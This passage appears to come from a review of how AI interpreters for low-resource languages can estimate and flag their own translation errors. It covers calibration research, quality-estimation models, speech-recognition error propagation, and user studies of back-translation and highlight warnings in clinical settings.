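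Setting a separate threshold for each language helps reduce errors but does not make the service equal. Du and colleagues needed about 200 questions with known answers per language to bring accuracy back to almost 95%. When Yao and colleagues fitted every language's threshold to the same 5% error rate, the share of requests the systems handled was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language.

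Someone who speaks both languages also has to produce those known answers, and such people are hard to find for Dinka or Khmu. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by training a confidence estimator in one language and using it in another. The paper studied mostly European languages, and it predicts that the estimator will do worse in languages that are less related, use another script or appear less in training data.

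Translating every request into English first nearly closed the gap at Yao and colleagues' 0.9 threshold. An AI interpreter cannot use this method, because its own translation is the output in doubt.

Machine-translated test material can also hide the problem. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by people and by a language model, and the models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. In Tamil reading comprehension, accuracy was 15 points below English with the human translation and 6 points below with the machine translation. A supplier that tests its Somali interpreter on machine-written Somali may therefore overestimate how well it works. Text that people wrote in their own language is a better test. Yao and colleagues used requests that speakers of 16 African languages had written themselves. Among requests that the systems got right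 in both the original and the English translation, they accepted the translation 25 to 33 points more often.

### Confidence in words

Many commercial models return only text, so the easiest way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the model for a percentage. In Grimbly's study, these percentages were less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities in African languages, with a calibration error of 0.56 against 0.43. In English, the two were equally well calibrated.

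Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared several kinds of confidence signal in seven languages, including Hindi and Japanese. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then phrases such as "probably", and finally stated numbers. Every signal was best calibrated in English. None of the seven languages is among those with the least data, so the order might differ in a language such as Somali.

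Native speakers also rated how confident various phrases sounded. Japanese speakers gave the most certain phrases lower ratings than speakers of the other languages, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful phrases higher ratings. A warning that sounds serious in English could sound mild in a faithful Hindi translation, so a supplier would have to test the wording in each language as well as the confidence scores behind it.

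Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, examined questions that these models got wrong because they misunderstood the language. In the intermediate steps, the models often wrote that they were unsure what the question meant, but then answered confidently. An interpreter built on such a model might write a usable warning in its intermediate steps but leave it out of the translation, so nobody in the room would see it.

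### From multiple-choice questions to interpreting

None of these studies tested an AI interpreter. Most used multiple-choice questions, where one letter is right and its probability is easy to read. A spoken sentence has many acceptable renderings, so a model may spread its probability over several good ones and seem unsure even though all of them are correct. A rendering can also be mostly right but get the dose wrong. Measuring confidence in translation therefore requires its own methods, and Grimbly's 7.6% doesn't show what share of Hausa sentences an interpreter could safely handle.

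The gap extends beyond multiple-choice questions. Zhou and colleagues had LLaMA3 answer factual questions and solve word problems in its own words. On both tasks, its calibration error, averaged over four confidence signals, was about twice as high in other languages as in English.

The choice of models also limits the evidence, since Grimbly's largest had 32 billion parameters and the strongest commercial models are probably much larger. Du and colleagues' newer models ranked their answers far better, with an AUROC of 0.85 in Tamil and 0.90 in English. They also got most of the Tamil questions right, which fits the pattern that ranking improves with accuracy. These results are encouraging for languages that new models handle well, but less so for languages such as Quechua and Guarani, where even the best model in Skorobogat and colleagues' translation test did badly.

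Evidence on the confidence of the strongest models comes almost entirely from English. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 of them to state their confidence on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. If a low-resource language makes every sentence a hard task, an interpreter built on such a model would be most overconfident with the patients it interprets least accurately. But LLaMA3's underconfidence outside English shows that overconfidence is not inevitable, so a supplier would have to measure calibration in each language.

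## How a translation system can estimate whether it is wrong

A system that flags doubtful sentences needs a measure of confidence in each translation. This measure can come from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it produces, the agreement between several translations of the same sentence, the confidence the model reports when prompted, or a second model that scores the translation.

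### Word probabilities

Before a translation model writes each token (a word or a piece of one), it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of the whole translation is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $x$ is the source sentence and $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the translation. The model already computes these numbers, so anyone with access to them can get the signal without extra computation.

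Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long sentences. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, even if every one is right. Averaging the probabilities avoids this but can hide a low probability on an important word. If a sentence has 19 tokens at 0.99 and one token, a dose, at 0.3, the average is 0.96.

Synonyms cause a more serious problem. Suppose a patient says in German that she will start her tablets tomorrow. The model gives "start", "begin" and "commence" a probability of 0.3 each, and wrong words share the remaining 0.1. It picks "start", which has a probability of only 0.3 even though the model puts 90% of its probability on correct words. A hospital that flagged every word below 0.5 would interrupt the patient over a correct translation.

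A language model can give a correct word a low probability when other words would also be correct. *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) traces this to two features of language models. The probabilities must add up to one, so several good words cannot all score high. Each training example also treats only one word as correct at each position. If one example translates a German sentence as "I will begin" and another as "I will start", the model minimizes its overall error by splitting the probability between "begin" and "start".

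Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible words, has the same weakness:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\log_2 p(v)$$

The entropy is zero when one word has all the probability. It is about 1.9 bits when three synonyms have a probability of 0.3 each and a single wrong word has 0.1. If "fifteen", "fifty" and "sixteen" replaced the synonyms at the same probabilities, the entropy would still be about 1.9 bits, but at most one of them would be right.

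An earlier method by Dinh and Niehues adds up the probabilities of all the leading candidates, which gives "start" a score of 0.9. This works if the candidates are synonyms. But it would also give "fifty" a score of 0.9 in the second example, so it could miss the kind of error a clinic most needs to catch.

Their newer method adds a second output layer, the Sigmoid Head, that scores each word independently, so several can score high. Training treats the reference word as right and ten other words as wrong, but excludes the leading candidates from the wrong words in case they are synonyms. It needs no human ratings, which helps in languages with few raters. But excluding the leading candidates also excludes any that are plausible but wrong, so the method may also score easily confused numbers too highly.

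None of these scores directly measures what a translation leaves out. If a model drops "not" from "do not take this with milk", the remaining words may all have high probabilities. *HalOmi* (2023), a benchmark for translation errors, therefore includes the task of predicting which source words a translation omits. It covers Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yorùbá, but with fewer than 200 examples per language pair. *OTTAWA* (2024) looks for omissions with a word aligner, a program that pairs source words with words in the translation.

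### Agreement between several translations

A system can translate the same sentence ten times with some randomness and compare the results, instead of reading probabilities. If the translations differ in meaning, at least some of them are wrong or the source is ambiguous.

Comparing exact wording would bring back the synonym problem, so the system first has to group translations that mean the same. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for Chinese sentences translated into English. GPT-4.1 judged whether pairs of translations were equivalent, and an algorithm then sorted the translations into groups. The spread over these groups is the semantic entropy:

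$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k} P(C_k)\,\log_2 P(C_k)$$

Here $P(C_k)$ is the share of translations in group $C_k$. If six translations of the patient's instructions read "start the tablets" and four read "begin the tablets", all ten form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. If six read "start" and four read "stop", the entropy is 0.97 bits, and the system should flag the sentence.

The method works without access to the model's internals, but it needs ten translations and many comparisons for every sentence, which is a lot of computation during a live conversation. It also needs a reliable way to tell whether two sentences in the target language mean the same thing. Models do this well in English, the language into which a Somali patient's answers are translated. For the doctor's questions, the system would have to compare ten Somali sentences, and a model that translates into Somali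 badly may also compare them badly.

Agreement between translations does not reveal an error the model makes every time. If the model has learned the wrong Somali word for a medicine, all ten translations may contain that word, giving a semantic entropy of zero. Such errors are more likely in a low-resource language, where the model can learn a word largely from a few bad training examples.

A related check translates the output back into the source language and compares it with the original. *AskQE* (2025) turns this into a question-answering test for people who know only the source language. A model writes questions about the original sentence, then answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the answer to "When should she take it?" is "every morning" in the original but "when she has no headache" in the back-translation, the doctor can tell what went wrong.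 The back-translation can also introduce a new error, or hide one in the first translation by reversing it.

### Asking the model

A large language model can also rate its own translation in words or numbers. This doesn't require access to probabilities, and synonyms should matter less because the model is rating whether a word is right rather than whether it would choose that word again.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) tested five ways of asking a model how certain it is about its translation. In the first, the model listed doubtful passages. In the other four, it rated each word or each token separately, using either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". Two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, translated from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. They gave the ratings in response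 to a separate prompt that did not reveal that the translation was their own.

Human annotators had already marked the errors in these translations. Marashian and colleagues used the F1 score to measure how well each signal detected those errors. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong tokens that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over the five languages, along with the calibration error, where lower is better.

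| Signal | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3 | Calibration error, Aya23 | Calibration error, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
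| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Random guessing | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |

In individual languages, the F1 scores of the seven signals ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. If precision and recall were both 0.23, 77% of the flags would be false alarms and 77% of the errors would go unflagged. The scores are low partly because errors were rare in these translations. Nearly all the signals beat random guessing, but an interpreter that used them to flag individual words would mostly interrupt people over words it had translated correctly.

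Entropy had the lowest calibration error, 0.05, but was not much better than the other signals at finding translation errors. A supplier that reported only the calibration error would therefore make the flags sound far more useful than they are.

The models' numbers were also coarse. All were multiples of 0.1, and at least 97% of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2. A threshold of 0.85 would therefore work exactly like one of 0.9.

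Stated confidence had little or no correlation with internal confidence. The strongest correlation, between the confidence stated for each word and the entropy, averaged 0.13 for Aya23 and 0.17 for Llama3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The two measures may therefore catch partly different errors, and combining them might work better than using either alone. A supplier that tests one cannot assume that the result holds for the other.

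None of the five language pairs includes a very low-resource language. Marashian and colleagues call for tests in such languages and warn against replacing human annotators with automatic labels there. If errors are more frequent in Somali or Dinka, more of the flagged words would be wrong by chance, which could raise the F1 score even if the model rated individual words less accurately. Both models are also much weaker than the best current ones, so the figures are a poor guide to what a 2026 interpreter could do.

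### Separate quality-estimation models

Quality estimation uses a separate model to score a translation without a human reference translation. CometKiwi, a widely used example, compares the source text with the translation and predicts the score a human would give. Developers train it on translations that people have rated. It can check any supplier's system because it needs only the source text and the output.

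Dinh and Niehues compared several kinds of signal using Tower, a language model for translation. The table shows each signal's correlation with translation quality, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none.

| Signal | Tower's own English–German translations | Biomedical translations, average of seven language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability | 0.148 | 0.098 |
| Summed leading candidates | 0.414 | 0.314 |
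| Sigmoid Head | 0.468 | 0.325 |
| Entropy over ten sampled translations | 0.093 | – |
| Asking the model | 0.293 | – |
| CometKiwi | 0.562 | 0.197 |

CometKiwi did best on the German translations, but the scores treated as true quality there came from another automatic model of the same family, which may have raised its result. On the biomedical translations, which humans had rated, it did worse than the Sigmoid Head. CometKiwi was trained on ratings of more general text, so a hospital cannot assume that a quality estimator that works well for news will also work for discharge instructions. The sampled-translation method in the table measured the spread of probabilities without grouping translations by meaning, so its poor result is little evidence of how well semantic entropy would work.

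The need for human ratings is a bigger obstacle in low-resource languages. For *SSA-COMET*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 63,000 ratings of translations into 13 African languages and trained new quality estimators on them. In Wolof, the best new estimator had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for an earlier African-language estimator. In Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the same new estimator reached only 0.24. Li and colleagues had no Emakhuwa ratings to train it on, and its underlying language model had probably never processed any Emakhuwa text.

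Large language models did better there. Given five rated examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 0.50 in Emakhuwa and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.48. Gemini also had the highest average rank correlation over ten of the languages, at 0.60. But in a related test, these models' scores were less accurate when they had to mark the errors first, which is discouraging for flagging individual words.

Collecting ratings is fairly cheap. Li and colleagues used two raters per language and paid each about $590 for 3,300 ratings. Disagreement between raters was a harder problem, because an estimator cannot learn a consistent standard from people who do not share one. In Zulu, the two raters' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.11, and the researchers had to filter the data heavily before training on it.

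Quality estimators can also overrate poor data. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) reports that estimators rated its automatically produced African-language training data about as highly as human translations. But the output of the system trained on that data, when compared with reference translations, fell short of the quality usual for European and Asian languages. The researchers could not explain the discrepancy without human checks, but one possible cause is that some of the languages were missing from the estimators' training data.

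### When the same score means different things

A quality estimator can rank translations well within each language and still give scores that hospitals cannot compare between languages. *INDICQE-APE* (Kanojia, Sindhujan and colleagues, 2026) found this in a test of nine systems on 12,730 translations, from English into six Indian languages and from Nepali, Sinhala and Estonian into English.

CometKiwi-XL, a larger version of CometKiwi, ranked translations best within a language, with an average correlation of 0.671 with human scores. GPT-5.5 reached 0.623. But when the researchers put all nine language pairs together, CometKiwi-XL's correlation fell to 0.554. They describe the score $m$ of a translation $x$ in language $\ell$ as

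$$m(x) = a_\ell + b_\ell\,q(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is its quality according to humans and $a_\ell$ is an offset for the language. The offset moves every score in that language up or down by the same amount, so the ranking within the language stays the same.

Suppose the offset is +10 points in Tamil and −10 in Gujarati, the slope $b_\ell$ is 1 in both, and the hospital flags every translation that scores below 70. A Tamil translation whose true quality is 62 scores 72 and passes, while a Gujarati translation whose true quality is 78 scores 68 and is flagged. The hospital would warn Gujarati speakers about some good translations and let some bad Tamil ones through.

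For CometKiwi-XL, the offsets had a correlation of −0.442 with quality, so scores tended to be too high in the languages where translation was worse. A single threshold would then give the least protection to patients with the worst translations. The other four systems for which Kanojia and colleagues estimated offsets had positive correlations. With only nine language pairs, the exact figure is unreliable, and one related measure changed sign when the set of translations changed. The drop from 0.671 to 0.554 is firmer evidence that this estimator's raw scores are not comparable across languages.

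The remedy is again to set a separate threshold for each language, and here also for each translation direction. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) does this when filtering training data, and also chooses the estimator separately for each direction. An AI interpreter could do the same if someone rated samples of its translations in both directions.

Kanojia and colleagues also examined translations that had low human scores but needed very little correction. Estimators ranked these less accurately than other translations with the same scores, in all four language pairs with enough examples. The effect was small, but such errors matter in a clinic, where correcting "fifteen" to "fifty" changes only one word.

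### Health and legal text

*Domain-Specific Quality Estimation for Machine Translation in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Patil Gurav, Ranu and colleagues, 2026) tested quality estimation on texts including health leaflets, contracts and official notices. The texts were translated from English into Hindi, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Gujarati, though not every language had every type of text. Language models scored each translation from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared these scores with human ones.

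The results varied widely between languages. With a plain instruction and no examples, Gemini's best correlation on health text was 0.81 in Marathi but 0.13 in Hindi. When the prompt included examples and a scoring guide, Hindi rose to 0.42 and Tamil fell from 0.37 to −0.04, which is no better than random scores. On legal text, the same additions raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.65. A supplier that tuned its prompt on legal text could therefore make its warnings less reliable on health text.

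Patil Gurav and colleagues conclude that commercial models with a scoring guide are the most reliable choice, but open models did better in their health results. The best open models averaged 0.51 without examples and 0.58 with them, while the Gemini models averaged 0.41 without examples and 0.29 with examples and the guide. All these figures use whichever model turned out best for each language. A hospital has to choose a model in advance, so it should expect lower figures.

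### Signals inside the model

A model's internal activity can contain more information about errors than the score it writes when asked. Kanojia and colleagues had tiny-aya-fire, a small open model, score translations into six Indian languages, and its scores had a 0.20 correlation with human scores. When they trained a small add-on to predict quality from one of its internal layers, the correlation rose to 0.53, close to GPT-5.5's 0.58. Patil Gurav and colleagues found that earlier layers usually predicted quality better than the last layer. With their best setting for legal text, the correlation was 0.43 from an earlier layer and 0.29 from the last.

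A detector might therefore keep working in languages the model handles badly. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They asked four open models for facts such as the capital of a county, and gave them multiple-choice questions on science and the humanities. One type of detector learned to recognise wrong answers from the model's internal activity. Two others, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, compared several sampled answers.

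On the questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 66% lower in Urdu than in English. The AUROC of a detector that read internal activity fell by only 11%, from 0.79 to about 0.70. Datta and colleagues suggest that detection declines less because it is a choice between two options, while answering requires choosing the right words from a large vocabulary. The detectors that read internal activity outperformed those that compared answers.

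The comparison makes the detectors look somewhat more reliable than they are, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In Urdu, the AUROC's margin above 0.5 fell by nearly a third. On the humanities questions in Bengali, accuracy fell by 36% and the AUROC by 22%. But guessing gets a quarter of these four-option questions right, and both measures lost about three-fifths of their margin above chance.

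The detectors also needed training examples in the language. One trained only on English had an AUROC of about 0.52 on the Urdu questions about capitals, barely better than chance. Training on all five languages raised it to about 0.67. This helps explain why Grimbly's results in African languages were so much worse. Those confidence signals came straight from the models, with no detector trained on labelled answers in each language.

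Datta and colleagues tested question answering, where a program can check each answer against a known one. For translation, bilingual people would have to label the examples. Each detector for the factual questions was trained on roughly 2,000 answers per language, which is fewer than a single rater scored for Li and colleagues. Labeling that many translations seems achievable for Somali or Hausa, but someone with medical knowledge would also need to decide which errors matter. Hindi, Bengali and Urdu all have far more text than Dinka or Khmu, so results in those three languages don't establish how well the approach would work in the languages with the least data.

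### Speech adds errors the translator cannot detect

In a chain of speech recognition and translation, both parts have to be right:

$$P(\text{both right}) = P(\text{transcript right}) \times P(\text{translation right} \mid \text{transcript right})$$

If speech recognition is right 90% of the time and translation is right 85% of the time given a correct transcript, both are right 76.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.85). A translation model that receives only the text might still average 85% confidence, because its estimate leaves out recognition errors. With a confidence threshold of 80%, the hospital would accept sentences that are right only about three times in four. The true figure may be slightly higher, because a recognition error can be harmless.

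*VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken questions in Telugu, gives an example of how such errors spread. The recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with a similar-sounding word, and the system answered "heat". When given the correct text, it had correctly answered "fungus". *PiDA* (2026) found that translations from Vietnamese into English scored 7 to 11 BLEU points lower with automatic transcripts than with clean ones. These errors still matter because chains clearly beat single models among open systems, as *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (2026) found.

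A recogniser also assigns probabilities to its words, but these need correcting before anyone relies on them. *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR* (2026) reports one test in which raw word probabilities had a calibration error of 24%. A small confidence model trained on speech from the same source cut this to 5% and also improved the ranking. This kind of training used 20,000 recorded utterances, more transcribed speech than many low-resource languages have.

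Bad transcripts also make quality estimators less accurate. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the estimator CometKiwi automatic transcripts of English talks in which about 24% of the words were wrong. Its agreement with human ratings fell from 0.33 to 0.28 for translations into German and from 0.36 to 0.29 for Chinese. If the recogniser writes "fifty" for "fifteen" and the translation also has "fifty", the translation matches the transcript, so an estimator that relies on the transcript will miss the error.

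### Carrying the recogniser's doubt forward

One solution is to let the estimator process the sound as well as the text. *Automatic Labelling of Speech Translation Errors* (Macháček, Züfle and Klejch, 2026) compared XCOMET, which processes only text, with Qwen2.5-Omni, which can also process audio. Three volunteers had marked errors in the translations of about 32 minutes of speech, and roughly half of those errors involved words that the recogniser had got wrong.

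XCOMET reached an F1 of 0.39 at marking errors in English-to-Czech translations. The human annotator, repeating the task a month later, reached 0.72 against their own earlier marks. In Hebrew, XCOMET marked almost nothing and scored 0.02, while Qwen with audio scored 0.18. Hebrew has far more resources than most languages in this debate, so error detection might also be poor in Khmu.

XCOMET was better at finding pure translation errors and Qwen was better at finding errors that began in speech recognition, but each led by only one or two points. Macháček and colleagues see the two as complementary. The test used only two recordings, and the system received speech already cut into sentences, whereas a live interpreter would have to divide the speech itself.

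Züfle and colleagues found that estimators with access to the audio tended to ignore it and judge a translation mostly by its text. They tested estimators on pairs of translations where only the speaker's voice showed which was right, for instance through stress or intonation. Existing speech-based estimators did no better than chance, and the new ones the team trained were also unreliable. An estimator that ignores the audio could miss a translation that turned a patient's hesitant answer into a firm one.

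Progress on ordinary errors is more encouraging. *HydraQE* (2026) describes an estimator that works directly from speech and did better than transcribing first and scoring the text. Its developers trained it partly on translations they deliberately corrupted. This method could suit low-resource languages because a program can produce the errors without human raters, but the artificial errors may not resemble those a real system makes.

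Another approach makes the translation model account for uncertainty in speech recognition. *Whisper-UT* (2025) gives the model the audio and the transcript, and trains it on transcripts with simulated errors so that it relies less on faulty ones. Translation improved only slightly overall (by 0.1 BLEU points in one Spanish test), but more where recognition was poor. The method prevents some errors but doesn't produce a confidence signal to show a doctor.

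A system could also translate the recogniser's best few guesses instead of only the first. If the guesses differ only between "tablet" and "tablets", they may produce the same Vietnamese translation, because Vietnamese nouns do not change in the plural, in which case the system need not interrupt. If they differ between "fifteen" and "fifty", the translations differ and the system should ask. This avoids flagging doubts that do not affect the translation, but it requires translating each uncertain sentence more than once.

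If the supplier has calibrated both parts, it can multiply their confidence scores to get an overall figure, such as the 76.5% above. It should still show the people in the room the two scores separately, because repeating a sentence can fix a recognition error but rarely fixes a translation error.

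## What people do when a translation is marked as doubtful

An accurate warning protects a patient only if someone responds to it sensibly. A doctor might ignore the warning and pass on the error, or stop trusting the system altogether and reject good translations too. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct translations and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers have tested several kinds of warning on people who could not check a translation themselves, mostly with written text and always with well-resourced languages.

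### Physicians and discharge instructions

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early medical test with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Google Translate had translated 28 sentences from real emergency department instructions into Chinese, and bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate. The participants decided whether they would give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese, first without help and then with one of two aids. Thirty of them saw a label from a quality-estimation model, estimating in words how much of the meaning the translation had kept. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English.

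Mehandru and colleagues gave each physician points for correct decisions and subtracted points for wrong ones, in proportion to the physician's confidence. The labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. But back-translation worked far better than the labels on the dangerous errors. The table shows how many physicians decided correctly on some of the sentences.

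| Instruction | Risk from the translation | With back-translation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

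The model's labels were too generous. Of the nine translations that carried a moderate or greater risk, it gave two its best label and five its second best, which is for translations that keep most of the meaning. A physician who trusted the labels would have handed over most of these nine translations. Back-translation erred in the other direction, and physicians who used it did worse on the adequate translations, probably because the second translation added its own errors and made good Chinese translations seem faulty.

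The physicians preferred the labels, rating their confidence in using them at work at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 1.6 for back-translation. They most wanted a simple indicator of whether the translation was correct. A hospital that chose an aid by asking its doctors might therefore pick the one that let more harmful errors through.

The participants were also told to assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient. This may have made them more willing to hand over an imperfect translation than if it were the patient's only source of instructions.

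### Sharing a translation with a neighbour

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) compared four aids for judging translations with 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant imagined passing official COVID-19 advice to a Spanish-speaking neighbour and decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share or needed a bilingual reviewer. The researchers had altered correct translations to create minor and critical errors, and bilingual annotators judged half of the resulting translations safe.

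As in the physicians' test, people decided first alone and then with help. Some saw coloured highlights on the Spanish words that a quality-estimation model had marked as wrong. Some read a short assessment by a language model, and others read a back-translation. The last group got a table of the questions and answers that the *AskQE* method produces from the original and the back-translation, with answers that differed shown in another colour.

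| Aid | Right in the end | Changed from right to wrong | Stayed wrong | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% | 4.94 |
| Written explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% | 4.06 |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% | 4.06 |
| Question-and-answer table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 4.00 |

Every aid except the highlights improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The tables gave the best final result, but their lead over back-translation was small enough to be due to chance. The back-translation group also improved more over its own unaided decisions, by 18.7% compared with 16.1% for the table group. Back-translation is also quicker to read than a table with two or three questions for each sentence, which is an advantage in a live conversation.

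The written explanations led more people to abandon a correct decision than any other aid did, yet participants trusted them almost as much as the tables (4.11 against 4.22 out of 5). Someone who knows no Spanish cannot check an explanation of a Spanish sentence's quality any better than she can check the sentence itself.

### Why a comparison can work better than a mark

When a word in a Spanish sentence is marked in red, an English speaker can see that something may be wrong, but not what. The translation may have turned "fever" into "cough", or it may only have the wrong verb ending. If a doctor can instead compare two English versions, she can see what changed and judge whether it matters for this medicine.

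The mark also requires the doctor to trust a second machine, the quality estimator. If it is too lenient in that language, it will leave bad translations unmarked and she may rely on them. In Ki and colleagues' experiment, when the estimator found nothing, the screen showed a message that the AI had not detected any errors, which is easy to read as an assurance that there were none. A back-translation can also mislead the doctor, but she uses her own judgement to assess it.

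One remedy is to mark the doubtful words in the user's original sentence instead of in the translation. *Using Source-Side Confidence Estimation for Reliable Translation into Unfamiliar Languages* (2025) describes an English-to-German prototype that highlights English words that may be mistranslated and suggests other wordings when the user selects one. A doctor who can't read German could then respond to the warning by rewording the sentence, which a highlight on the German would not help them do.

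An older experiment suggests that moving the mark is not enough. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues had 52 English speakers write messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, which software translated into Czech or Estonian. The writers could reword their English until they were satisfied. Depending on the message, they saw a back-translation, red highlights on the English words likely to cause errors, suggested paraphrases, or some combination of these.

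People rated their confidence in the result at 4.15 out of 5 with back-translation alone, 3.71 with back-translation and highlights, and 2.84 with highlights alone. The overall scores that native speakers of Czech and Estonian gave the translations varied much less, at 4.24, 4.26 and 4.13. The aids therefore affected people's confidence far more than the quality of their messages. This may be partly because the highlighter was poor at finding wrong words, with an F1 score between 0.14 and 0.37 in the three systems tested.

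The later experiments, in which back-translation led to better decisions, involved a different task, so this result does not necessarily contradict them. Physicians and neighbours only had to accept or refuse a translation, while Zouhar and colleagues' writers had to improve one in a language they did not know. Knowing that a sentence was mistranslated does not show which English wording would translate correctly. A doctor using an AI interpreter faces both tasks, and the evidence that back-translation helps is stronger for deciding whether to accept a translation. If her second attempt also looks wrong, calling a human interpreter makes more sense than continuing to reword.

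### People who get no warning

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested whether 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington would notice bad translations without any aid. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish, each with an English translation, and for each message chose which of two photographs showed the place she meant. The second and third translations contained errors.

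In one message, the woman wrote that she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages. The English translation read "Write letters and signs of many languages". One of the photographs showed a wall of handwritten notes, but the correct one showed a floor covered in characters.

Visitors with good Spanish noticed every type of error. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes in meaning. Those with no Spanish did not reliably notice even the awkward English, although other English speakers had spotted it when the researchers checked the material. Visitors with little or no Spanish also chose the wrong photograph more often when the translation was misleading, and the type of error did not significantly affect how confident they felt.

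Xiao and colleagues concluded that people who knew no Spanish relied on bad translations mainly because they could not assess them and had nothing else to use, not because they believed them. This is discouraging for general warnings, because someone who is warned that the system may make mistakes may already suspect it, and still has the same translation and no way to judge it. However, Xiao and colleagues did not test a warning, and the stakes in their study were low.

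The visitors also learned after each choice whether they had been right. Those misled by an error were then slightly less willing to use the tool again than those who saw a harmless change of meaning (2.90 versus 3.00 out of 5). Patients rarely get such feedback, and one who takes her tablets on the wrong days may never trace the mistake to the interpreter.

### Recorded speech

*Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested a task closer to interpreting. Its 45 participants listened to recorded French passages and read English machine translations of them. For each sentence, they could keep the machine translation or request a professional one, much as a doctor might call in an interpreter for a difficult point. A question-answering program then used the resulting text to answer a question about the passage. Participants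 earned points for a right answer, minus a deduction for each professional translation, and were penalized for a wrong one.

One group of 15 had no aid, another saw the system's transcript of the French, and the third saw suspect English words highlighted.

| | No aid | Transcript | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 64.6% | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Final score, everyone | 46.9 | 49.8 | 38.5 |
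| Final score, basic French | 39.6 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Final score, fluent French | 71.0 | 54.2 | 43.0 |

With highlights, participants gave the most right answers but got the lowest score. They tended to request a professional translation of anything highlighted, which helped them catch more errors but lowered their score because many of the requests were unnecessary. Whether this is a bad result depends on how burdensome each request is. A few unnecessary calls to an interpreter are well worth making to prevent one error in a consent to surgery, but they may not be for a routine appointment where each call involves a long wait.

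The participants with only basic French are the most like a typical doctor or official, and their results differ from the overall ones. They scored best with highlights and worst with transcripts, presumably because they could barely read the French. But each group had only four or five of them, too few for a firm conclusion. They also didn't improve with practice. As the task went on, they requested more and more translations to avoid the penalty, while the others learned where the system tended to fail.

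The estimator that produced the highlights had a correct English version of each passage to work from. No live system has one, so highlights in a clinic would lack that advantage.

*OUVIA* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of disclosure, which told speakers what their listener had understood. In the study, 174 people read short requests aloud in English, about half of them on health. One of four systems translated each recording into Portuguese text, and a Portuguese speaker answered questions about the text. A bilingual person then marked the answers and scored the translation. The speakers rated their satisfaction with the translation, their trust in it and whether they would use it in real life, both before and after learning these results.

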